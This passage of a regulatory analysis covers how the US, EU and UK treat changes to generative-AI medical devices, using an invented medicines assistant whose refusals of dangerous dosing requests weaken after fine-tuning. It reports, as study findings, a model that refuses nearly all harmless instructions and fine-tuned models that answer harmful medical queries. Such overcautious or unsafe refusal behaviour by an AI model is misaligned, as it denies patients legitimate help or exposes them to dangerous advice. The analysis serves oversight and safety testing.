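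In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes a manufacturer could handle within its own quality system, the procedures and records that device law requires it to keep. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from documenting the change to obtaining FDA authorisation before making it.

It would be better to decide which changes go to the FDA by how they affect the device's behaviour in the manufacturer's tests than by which component changed. A rule that sent new base models to the FDA and left new prompts to the manufacturer could miss large changes in behaviour. In the hospital robot study, adding one reminder to the prompt made the smaller MedGemma refuse nearly all harmless instructions. Under a rule based on behaviour, the manufacturer would have to run the tests after every change,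 including those that look trivial.

In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to the base developer's updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. Existing law is poorly suited to this situation because a base developer that hosts the model could change the device for every patient before the manufacturer had decided whether the change needed a new 510(k).

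### How a foundation model master file would work

Drug regulation offers a precedent for reviewing a component whose maker wants to keep its methods secret. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), gives the example of a gel capsule. Its manufacturer may not want to share the ingredients or the production method, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

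A foundation model master file would apply the same idea to base models, using a filing programme that the FDA already runs for devices:

1. The base developer voluntarily sends the FDA confidential information about its model.
2. The base developer gives a device manufacturer permission to refer to the file.
3. The manufacturer refers to the file in its own application, without necessarily seeing what is in it.
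4. FDA reviewers read the file together with the manufacturer's evidence on the finished device.

The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses it supports and its known failures in health care. It could also include benchmark results for different patient groups, describe the guardrails, commit to giving notice of updates, and state whether audit logs are available. Several manufacturers could refer to the same file, so each would not have to reproduce information it may not have.

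The file would not authorise the base model for any medical use. The same model might power a therapy chatbot and a tool that drafts radiology reports, which would have different users, fine-tuning and risks. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

For change B, the entries on guardrails and updates would be the most useful. If a base developer recorded a change like OpenAI's move to safe partial answers, a reviewer would know to ask whether the company's refusal test still measured safety. A test that counts only explicit refusals could show a lower refusal rate even if the model had become safer.

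The plan's weakness is that the file gives information to the FDA but not necessarily to the manufacturer, which has to decide whether a change needs review. If the manufacturer decides that it does not, FDA reviewers may have no reason to open the file. A base developer could close much of this gap by sending its medical customers a short notice with each version, stating whether it had changed the refusal training or the content policy. The notice would reveal little about how the developer built the model.

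### Why would a base developer file?

The FDA acknowledges that base developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and Question 25 asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A general-purpose developer may earn little from medical devices, and a file would take work to prepare and keep up to date. Filing could also bring the developer closer to device regulation. Google, for example, tries to avoid such regulation through its licence for MedGemma.

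Innolitics thinks disclosure could give a base developer a competitive advantage, which is plausible for developers that want medical customers. It suggests that developers publish the information in their model cards. This would also help manufacturers, who could read a model card but might never see a confidential file. Innolitics also reports that FDA staff suggested the master file programme for a base model as early as 2024, citing the minutes of a meeting on one of Innolitics' own projects.

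The FDA would have difficulty requiring base developers to submit a file, because it regulates medical devices and a base developer may not make any. It could instead give medical companies a reason to prefer developers that submit one, for example by asking fewer questions about a base model that has a good file. Companies using models that nobody submits a file for would then be at a disadvantage. These might include open-weight models from small developers or from developers that have moved on to other products.

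### Moving the medicines assistant to a new base model

In change B, the company has copies of both the old and the new base model, so it can choose when to switch. It could then re-benchmark the device by rerunning its original tests and comparing the results with those from before the first sale. A PCCP might cover some such changes, but Hall Render notes that they are hard to specify in advance. A company can describe the tests a future base model must pass, but not how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. Since nearly every weight in the device may change, a new 510(k) is safer.

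Repeating the original tests is difficult. The new base model may have been trained on public test questions. The FDA recognises this problem, and one of its ideas is that independent organisations could hold test sets that developers cannot access. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes another problem, which affects tests that use recorded conversations. A new model may respond differently, and the user's next message will then be different too. Suppose a patient asks whether to take four tablets after missing two. The old version asked which medicine they meant, and in the recording the patient then names it. If the new version simply says yes, the rest of the recording no longer fits. The company can still reuse single questions, but to test whole conversations it would need actors, simulated patients or new users.

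In the hosted variant, the company can't run any of these tests in time without the base developer's cooperation. Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts for terms on versions, update notices, audit rights and contingency plans. A contract can fix the model version that the company's product uses until a stated date. It should also cover any filters that the base developer runs around the model, because changing those could alter refusals without changing the version number.

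The length of notice matters as much as the promise to give it. If a base developer retired a model on 30 days' notice, and the replacement needed a new 510(k) that took 85 days, as UpDoc's did, the medical company would have to withdraw its assistant temporarily or release a version the FDA had not reviewed. It would also need time to fine-tune and test the new version before applying. A small medical company may lack the bargaining power to get six months' notice from a large supplier, which is a strong argument for using an open-weight model in a product like this.

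Regular testing is a backstop against changes that nobody announces. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a performance test repeated every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model unexpectedly. The number of prompts depends on how many false alarms the company can tolerate. If it accepts about one a year, and knows that the normal refusal rate is 95%, then the number it needs each night is roughly

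n = (2.78 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10))² / 0.05² ≈ 300

Here 2.78 corresponds to a false alarm on one night in 365, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting, on the first night, a fall to 90%. Testing a new sample of 300 dangerous requests every night is practical if a model does the grading. But patients could have used the altered version for most of a day before the test, so nightly tests cannot replace advance notice.

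### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice conflicted. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is a good argument against leaving the job to doctors, who have little time to test a model's refusals, but it does not settle how to divide the job between two developers. The derivative developer can test the finished device but may not know how the base model was trained, while the base developer knows the training but not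 the device. The American Medical Association calls more generally for "risk-based oversight that protects patients" and that supports responsible innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contains the most detailed industry position. It draws on feedback from the base developers, device makers and health systems among the Chamber's members. The Chamber supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence, but does not want the grid to become a new classification system or automatically trigger a particular review route. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two manufacturers might otherwise place similar devices differently. It also objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. In its view, a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is very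 different from one that recommends an immediate change of medicine.

The medicines assistant would often be in the second group, so the Chamber's last point would not help it much. The Chamber's objection to "competency" tests matters more here. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in a device's intended use, because it thinks "competency" implies a general, human-like ability. That warning about the word is fair, but the Chamber's examples of tasks, such as gathering information and identifying treatments, do not include declining a request. A company that tested only its device's intended tasks could fail to check whether the device refuses requests when it should, which is what S.2 is for.

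Device makers and medical groups had already disagreed about whether new rules were necessary. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient. The American College of Radiology said that the agency needed to update its review routes. The FDA discussion paper's questions on base models partly support the radiologists, since the present rules do not deal well with a change that the manufacturer did not make.

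### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

In Question 18, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeated benchmarking, reviews of real conversations by independent clinicians, and checks for gradual decline in performance. MedTech Dive reports that the manufacturer would be responsible for the monitoring, possibly with roles for others. The law firm Katten points out in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that monitoring may also have to cover the base model.

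Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, and that the developer has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies bring devices to market and proposed the trade to the FDA in 2024, so it is not neutral. Still, the argument has some force when base models change often, because a long study of one version may reveal little about the version that replaces it a year later.

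The trade works much less well for dangerous requests, because they are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 with the medicines assistant contains a dangerous dosing request, and that the assistant answers 10% of those requests. One conversation in 10,000 would then contain an answer it should have withheld. Clinicians who reviewed 500 random conversations a month would have about a 5% chance of seeing one. If a safer version answered only 5% of the requests, the chance would be about 2.5%, so the reviewers could not tell the two versions apart. If software first picked out 500 dangerous requests for them to review, they would find about 50 bad answers from the more dangerous version and 25 from the safer one, but patients would already have received those answers.

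The FDA also risks relaxing its demands before sale without securing monitoring after sale, which would leave it with less evidence at both stages. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, and medical groups said manufacturers should do it. Industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements and wanted the FDA to use its existing rules.

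A sensible trade would depend on the kind of evidence. Some uncertainty about whether patients understand the assistant's explanations, or use it as intended, could be acceptable at the start, because this may become clear only after sale. But a company can test refusal with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts before any patient is exposed, at a small fraction of the cost of a clinical study, so there is little reason to postpone that test.

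## A tuned open-weight model under European Union device law and the AI Act

The FDA is still asking how it should treat a change of base model. In the European Union, two laws affect such a change. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, governs the medicines assistant as a device. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk, and from August 2028 it will add duties for AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission uses the amount of computing in a modification to decide when those rules apply to the company that modified the model.

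Suppose the company in the invented example sells its assistant in the EU and then makes change A, the second round of fine-tuning, which lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 90%.

### Intended purpose and risk class

The MDR defines a product's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. As in the United States, the manufacturer is the company that sells the assistant, not the developer of the base model.

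The EU's highest court ruled in *SNITEM and Philips France* that software can be a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Khan and Saeed (2026) cite this ruling in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* and describe a formalist reading of the law, under which only the manufacturer's declared purpose counts. They prefer a functional reading, under which it also matters whether the software foreseeably influences decisions about individual patients.

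Which of these readings applies could determine whether a product comes under device law when fine-tuning changes what it refuses to answer. For example, a maker might sell a chatbot as a source of general information on medicines, and the chatbot might decline questions about a person's own dose. If fine-tuning makes it answer those questions, it becomes a device on the functional reading but perhaps not on the formalist one.

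Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An overdose of insulin or morphine can kill, so a literal reading puts the medicines assistant in class III. The company could argue for class IIb, because under official guidance the class also depends on how much the software's information contributes to the decision. Khan and Saeed place their own example, a system that tells patients how urgently they need care, in class IIb.

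### When a notified body must approve a change

The company has a strong reason to prefer class IIb. For a class III device, the notified body examines the technical documentation of that particular device, and the manufacturer needs its approval for any later change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. This threshold is lower than the American one for a new 510(k), which requires a possible *significant* effect. Another round of fine-tuning on clinical dialogues would clearly meet the European threshold, and the notified body would then decide whether to supplement the certificate or carry out a new assessment.

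For class IIb devices, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the documentation of a representative device from each group. The company must report plans for substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. A new version of an existing assistant may not count as either, so the company could assess change A under its own procedures and release it, unless its contract with the notified body requires more. The notified body might learn of the change at its next yearly audit.

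Manufacturers often consult MDCG 2020-3, official guidance on which changes to a device are "significant". It applies to devices certified under the EU's older directives, which may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. As Khan and Saeed point out, changes to a device certified under the MDR itself are mainly a matter for the notified body and the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer can borrow ideas from the guidance's software flowchart, but following it does not satisfy the MDR.

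A notified body that did review change A would have good legal grounds to ask about refusals. The MDR requires manufacturers to control risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. It also requires devices that lay people operate to suit their skills and reduce the risk of error. A patient who has misread a label is an obvious case. However, the MDR does not specify a refusal test, so the reviewer would have to think to ask for one.

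### A hospital that tunes its own model

So far the company has made every change itself. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone else who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that fine-tuned the company's assistant on its own patient conversations would probably take on those obligations. Article 16 does not apply to the company's original use of the base model, because the base model was not a device.

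A hospital may avoid most of the manufacturer's duties under Article 5(5), which covers devices that health institutions make and use only in-house. The regulation's preamble mentions modifying devices as well as making them. The hospital needs no notified body, but it must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. Its other main obligations are as follows:

- It must make and use the device under a suitable quality management system.
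- It must not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It must document why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It must publish a declaration about the device, review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale, and it becomes harder to use as the market grows. A hospital that tunes an open-weight model to answer questions about medicines could rely on it while no comparable product exists, but once the company's assistant is on sale, the hospital must explain why that product is unsuitable. Sending the weights to a hospital run by a different legal entity would break the conditions, even without payment.

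This is the weakest point in the MDR for refusals. The hospital may tune the model on free-form conversations, the kind of data most likely to weaken refusal, and no outside body has to review the result before patients or staff use it. One advantage the hospital has over a distant manufacturer is that its pharmacists can read the conversations. It could also restrict the tool to pharmacists, which would make over-refusal the more common problem.

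The AI Act might not fill this gap. A device is high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products only if it needs a third-party assessment, and an in-house device does not. The hospital's model would therefore probably not be subject to the duties for high-risk systems unless it fell into one of the Act's separate high-risk categories, such as systems for prioritising emergency calls.

### Starting from what the model can do

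Even a manufacturer that follows the MDR carefully may overlook refusals because its risk analysis starts with the device's intended use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that this usual method suits fine-tuned general models badly. The method, which they call walking forward, presumes that the device does one thing. The manufacturer defines the intended use, then estimates the risks of that use, reduces them and monitors what remains.

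Their example is a tool that reads chest X-rays and patient notes to support family doctors' referrals for suspected lung cancer. If a doctor instead asks it to rule out a lung abscess and it answers, the tool is doing something its maker did not analyse, although nobody has altered the software.

The model may also invent symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the notes. The manufacturer cannot estimate how often this will happen, so it has to rank the hazard by severity alone. If it assumes the worst outcome for every invented symptom, no such tool would be acceptable, but if it assumes a mild outcome, it will accept dangerous errors. Further training with human feedback helps only partly, because reviewers can penalise false medical statements but will find it harder to spot a plausible symptom that this patient does not have.

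Onitiu and colleagues propose that the manufacturer settle the intended use last. It would first explore what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions. From that it would work out who might use the model and for what, which risks its controls leave or create, and which risks it can only monitor. This order could matter for the medicines assistant. A company that starts from "answers patients' questions about their medicines" would naturally consider wrong doses and missed interactions. If it started from the model's abilities, it would also find that the model can state a lethal dose, and it would have to decide when the model should do so.

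The stronger parts of the argument face good objections. In law, the manufacturer defines a device's intended purpose, so what a doctor types does not change it. The abscess question falls outside that purpose, but manufacturers already have to consider foreseeable misuse and revise their analysis throughout the device's life. A careful company could therefore find the same hazards by walking forward, and Onitiu and colleagues present their method as a complement to the existing one. They also describe language models as gaining new uses in service. This does not fit the medicines assistant, because although its answers vary with the conversation, its weights stay fixed until the company releases a new version.

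Khan and Saeed are more optimistic about existing procedures because they think manufacturers can handle most AI-specific risks within the risk and quality systems that device law already requires. Manufacturers could also build a narrower product, as UpDoc did by having fixed software set the dose.

Walking backward is easiest to defend as practical advice, because a list built from the intended use can omit behaviours such as refusing dangerous requests. But the method depends on knowing the base model. Onitiu and colleagues note that many open-source models would count as software of unknown provenance. Under the standard for medical software, this category leaves the manufacturer to analyse a component that someone else made. They call for more documentation from the base developer.

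### What counts as a substantial modification

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company will face a second test for changes. The rule on reassessment, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. (The EU's Product Liability Directive uses the same term with a different definition.)

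Change B, the move to a new base model, would almost certainly qualify unless the company had planned for it. Recital 128, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing nearly every weight in the device is a bigger change.

Change A is a harder case. The high-risk requirements include risk management, accuracy and robustness, so doubling the number of dangerous requests the assistant answers should affect compliance. But the company could say it had planned the change if it had written in its original documentation that it would fine-tune the model every six months on new dialogues and keep accuracy above a stated level.

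Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance. The company determined the fine-tuning in advance, but not the fall in refusals. The article's wording suggests that a plan protects the company only for the effects it describes. That would be a better result than under an American plan with no refusal criterion.

That exception may not apply to the assistant. It covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale, which according to the recital means adapting automatically, and the assistant does not learn between releases. The company would have to rely on the general definition, which excludes planned changes for every kind of system but does not mention performance. Authorities could still apply it to performance in the same way, since an unexpected fall in performance is hard to describe as foreseen.

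Until official standards arrive, Khan and Saeed suggest a simpler approach, which is to treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance characteristics recorded in the technical documentation. In their example, a base developer retrains its model and a medical product's urgency ratings shift, although the medical company has done nothing. The company would retest the product against its earlier results, inform the notified body and return to the last validated version while it waits.

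This approach would catch change A only if the company had recorded a refusal rate, and in the hosted variant the company may have no earlier version to return to.

Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU instrument yet establishes an equivalent of the American PCCP. The AI Act includes the basic idea of a planned change but lacks detailed guidance on what a plan should contain. The MDR has no matching exemption, so a plan accepted under the AI Act would not by itself remove the need for a notified body's approval under the MDR.

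EU law now mentions refusal training, but in a different context. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, filters and usage restrictions as possible safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for dangerous medical advice, but it would have to deal with over-refusal, which is a much bigger problem for questions about doses than for these images.

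### What the base developer has to pass on

To test its assistant properly after change B, the company would like to know how the new base model was trained to refuse requests. The AI Act gives it two possible ways to get that information.

Article 53 applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep documentation up to date and actively provide it to companies that build on the model. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input and output formats, integration requirements and training data. It should help those companies understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". Refusal behaviour could come under limitations, but the list does not mention refusal rates or changes in refusal training. The acceptable-use policy states what the developer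 forbids, which may differ from what the model refuses.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude from the exemption any licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably has to provide the documentation. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions that protect public safety, but Google's ban on uses of MedGemma that could make Google a device manufacturer mainly protects Google, so it is doubtful that MedGemma qualifies.

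The second route is Article 25's supply-chain rule, which requires the company and the supplier of a model in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer could therefore be exempt from documenting its open model under Article 53 and still owe its medical customers an agreement under Article 25.

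It is unclear how this would work for a model that anyone can download. The base developer may not know that the company exists. A standard licence could count as the written agreement, but it would have to contain something useful, and a licence that supplies the model "as is" does not.

The European Union strengthened another part of Article 25 in the Omnibus. When someone substantially modifies a high-risk system and becomes its provider, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. If a hospital tuned the company's assistant and took over as provider, the company would have to disclose what it knew about weakened refusals. This duty covers finished AI systems, so the company cannot use it to get the same information from the developer of a bare model. Breaching either duty in Article 25 can lead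 to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

Khan and Saeed warn that a medical company may carry the full burden of compliance and have no contractual way to make a foreign base developer cooperate. They advise companies to demand the documentation as a condition of purchase, which is sound advice for a hosted model but of little use for a free download. The European Commission notes that companies building on a model can also complain to its AI Office about a developer that breaks the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine such developers.

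### The one-third threshold

A company that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. The AI Act does not specify when this happens. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, it happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test for such a change is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

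A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to produce its output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If the developer trained the company's 8-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The table compares that figure with the company's fine-tuning and with one of the Alpaca runs by Cao and colleagues on a model of the same size. The last row generously assumes 500 tokens for each of their 1,600 examples.

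| Training | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times above |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | |
| The company's fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times below |
| Alpaca run | 0.8 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 6 million times below |

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the base developer used, a substitute threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, this threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The fine-tuning would still be nearly 7,000 times too small to reach it.

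The last row shows why compute is a poor indicator of whether a model's refusals have changed. Those runs badly weakened the model's refusals, while the same number of mathematics examples left them intact. The difference came from the content of the data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

The Commission wanted a threshold that small companies could calculate easily, not a test for unsafe models, and it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. A modification above the threshold probably involves a lot of new data, which is relevant to the duties on documentation and copyright. If the base model poses systemic risk, the modification could also change that risk in ways the original developer could not foresee. The Commission set the threshold relative to the base model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model.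 It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not help patients much either. A modifier that crosses it must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its new training data. It does not have to test the model's refusals unless the base model poses systemic risk and the fuller safety duties apply.

With hosted fine-tuning, it is also unclear who the modifier is. If the company uploads its dialogues and the base developer's service does the training, the developer keeps control of the weights, which the Commission considers an important factor in deciding whose modification it is. If the modification counts as the developer's, the threshold is irrelevant, because the Commission treats later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle.

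The gap is more serious for models that nobody sells as devices. UltraMedical answered most MedHarm queries unsafely. If its makers publish it for research with no medical intended purpose, the MDR does not apply to them. Their fine-tuning also almost certainly fell far below the threshold of one third of the original compute. Any duty to test the model's refusals would begin only when another company put it into a medical product.

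### The law in early December 2026

The company's small compute bill does not exempt it from the rules for its finished product:

| Duties | Do they bind the company? | Since or from |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's duties under the MDR | Yes | Already in force |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI system | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider's duties for a high-risk AI system | Yes, if the device needs a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
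| Provider's duties for a general-purpose model | No, the fine-tuning is far below the threshold | 2 August 2025 for new models |

Developers of base models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so a company building on it may have to wait until then for the documentation.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay also covers Article 25, so the company cannot yet insist on a written agreement with its base developer. The duties may also change, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit for products whose own legislation already gives equal or better protection.

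For devices already on sale by August 2028, the high-risk duties will apply only after a significant change in design. If the company launches the assistant in 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly, it can keep selling it under the MDR alone, although a version intended for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030. Moving to a newer and safer base model would probably be a significant design change and bring in all the new duties, so the company might keep an old model for longer than it should to avoid them. It is debatable whether another round of fine-tuning would also count as a significant change.

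A larger change may follow from the MDR reform that the Commission proposed in December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, which Parliament and the member states have not yet adopted. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the relevant product law has to incorporate its requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

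Supporters of the move argue that device makers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws, because notified bodies already review software, risk management and clinical evidence. Opponents reply that device law lacks detailed rules on training data, human oversight and logging, and that patients would lose protection unless the MDR gained equivalent rules. The preamble to the Omnibus partly supports the opponents, since it describes the AI Act as adding protection against specific risks, including "unpredictable model behaviour", without duplicating product law.

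Neither side has a decisive case on refusal. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not require a refusal test, and a notified body can already ask for one under the MDR. The supply chain is a stronger reason for caution. If devices moved to Section B, Article 25 would no longer apply to them, and the company would lose its right to an agreement with the base developer. Article 53 would still apply, because it governs models rather than devices, but it exempts many open models and does not clearly cover refusals.

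The proposed reform would also let manufacturers and their notified bodies agree on plans for future changes. That would bring the EU closer to the American system and might spare the company a separate approval for each round of fine-tuning. The notified body would then have to insist that the plan include refusal criteria, as an FDA reviewer would.

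## Model updates in the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China

The EU reform would let a manufacturer agree on future changes with its notified body. Japan has had such a system since 2020, and the United Kingdom has drafted one. South Korea has written guidance specifically for generative devices. China's regulator distinguishes updates that change the algorithm from those that only add training data.

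### Common principles for change plans

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for PCCPs in devices that use machine learning. The principles are short and do not bind anyone. A plan should be:

- focused and bounded, covering specific changes within the device's original intended use
- based on risk throughout
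- based on evidence that the benefits still outweigh the risks after each change
- transparent to users about the changes and how they affect performance
- written for the device's whole life, including monitoring after sale

Health Canada applies the principles by letting manufacturers include a PCCP in a licence application for all but the lowest-risk class of machine-learning devices.

To meet the first principle, a plan for updating a language model needs to limit how the model's behaviour may change, as well as the training method and data. For example, a plan to "fine-tune every six months on new clinical dialogues" names one method and one kind of data, but such training can still weaken the model's refusals.

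In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the British, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese regulators, finalised a document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical software in general, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. IMDRF (2026) limits these plans to changes that would otherwise need authorisation and that stay within the software's original intended purpose. Each member decides whether to put this into its own law.

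### The British test for a significant change

Device law in Great Britain still rests on the EU directives that the MDR replaced, while Northern Ireland follows current EU law. If a change is "significant" or "substantial", the manufacturer may have to notify its approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body) or have the device reassessed. The MHRA accepts in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that this test is hard to apply to AI. The most relevant guidance is old, manufacturers often consult newer EU guidance written for a different law, and approved bodies are still working out their approach case by case.

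The maker of PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses images of tissue slides, improved the data and the model for version 1.1. Performance rose, while the intended purpose, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. MHRA says current guidance does not make clear when such an update counts as non-significant. Manufacturers may therefore submit a full application for a small improvement, or release an important change without enough scrutiny.

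In the invented example, Change A, the second round of fine-tuning, would look much like version 1.1 to an approved body that saw only the purpose and the accuracy figures. The rules don't make clear whether Change A is significant. Change B, the move to a new base model, is almost certainly significant.

However, there may be no approved body to ask. The old directives put much software in class I, the lowest class, unless it allows direct diagnosis. A company could argue that an assistant that answers questions about medicines does not diagnose anything, and so put it in class I, even though it might be class III in the EU. The company would then decide about both changes itself. Experts advising MHRA also pointed out that nobody checks the stated intended purpose of a class I device when it enters the market.

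MHRA supports PCCPs, but the current British rules do not formally provide for them. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which MHRA (2026) published for comment on 8 May 2026, would change that. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK medical devices regulations* explains that once an approved body had approved the plan, the manufacturer could make the planned changes without full recertification. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives December 2026 as the proposed date of adoption and June 2027 as the expected start, with a three-year transition for most devices.

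The draft provisions on plans do not cover class I devices. A class I assistant would not need a plan to update, but without one, no outside reviewer would have a natural occasion to ask for a refusal criterion.

The reforms would also indefinitely recognise EU certification, which DAC Beachcroft describes as the main route to the British market for more than 90% of products. For companies using this route, how the EU treats changes would probably matter more than the new British plans.

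### What the AI Airlock found about language models

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and regulators test how existing rules work on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. Several of the products used language models.

One of them, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. Such a tool is meant to document what was said, but it can also suggest a diagnosis. MHRA reports possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and about 20% with them. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* makes the general point that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces.

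TORTUS tested two safeguards, first offline and then on real consultations without letting the results affect care. The first safeguard removed invented content and worked in both settings. The second, designed to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions, greatly reduced drift offline but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the model. The second safeguard's lack of effect is hard to reconcile with the fall from 39% to 20%, unless the first safeguard caused most of that fall. MHRA does not explain the discrepancy, and both results come from a single product.

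The real-use result is still a reason not to build a refusal test for the medicines assistant mainly from openly malicious requests.

NHS England's entry, a tool called Safe Summarisation, comes closest to change B. It uses a language model to write hospital discharge summaries, and the team drafted a PCCP covering changes to prompts, reference data, monitoring settings and the base model. Each kind of change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off. For each proposed change, the plan identified the relevant measures, such as invented content and completeness, and blocked the change until the new version passed. The team monitored the same measures in daily use.

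This is a much better design than a list of permitted changes with one accuracy target. The plan was for a summariser, which seldom has to refuse anything, so it would need extra measures for the medicines assistant. The team also found that replacing the base model could be a major or minor event, depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and reasoned similarly. The hospital robot study, in which the two sizes of MedGemma had opposite results, suggests that family is a weak guide to refusals.

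MHRA concluded that the type of technical change alone cannot determine whether a change is significant. The assessment should also consider the device's clinical role, its autonomy, how people use it and how much a human checks its output. Another participant, the skin cancer tool DeepX AI, includes a step in which a clinician confirms the result. Removing that step could increase the risk even if the model stayed the same.

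The hosted variant of change B remains the hardest case. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) warns that the behaviour of devices based on language models "can shift significantly without explicit design changes". Airlock participants said that base models from other companies can alter a device in ways that are hard to trace to a particular change. A test for significant changes can only be applied once someone has noticed a change. British law has required more active monitoring after sale since June 2025, but MHRA admits that these rules also assume changes in performance are distinct and detectable.

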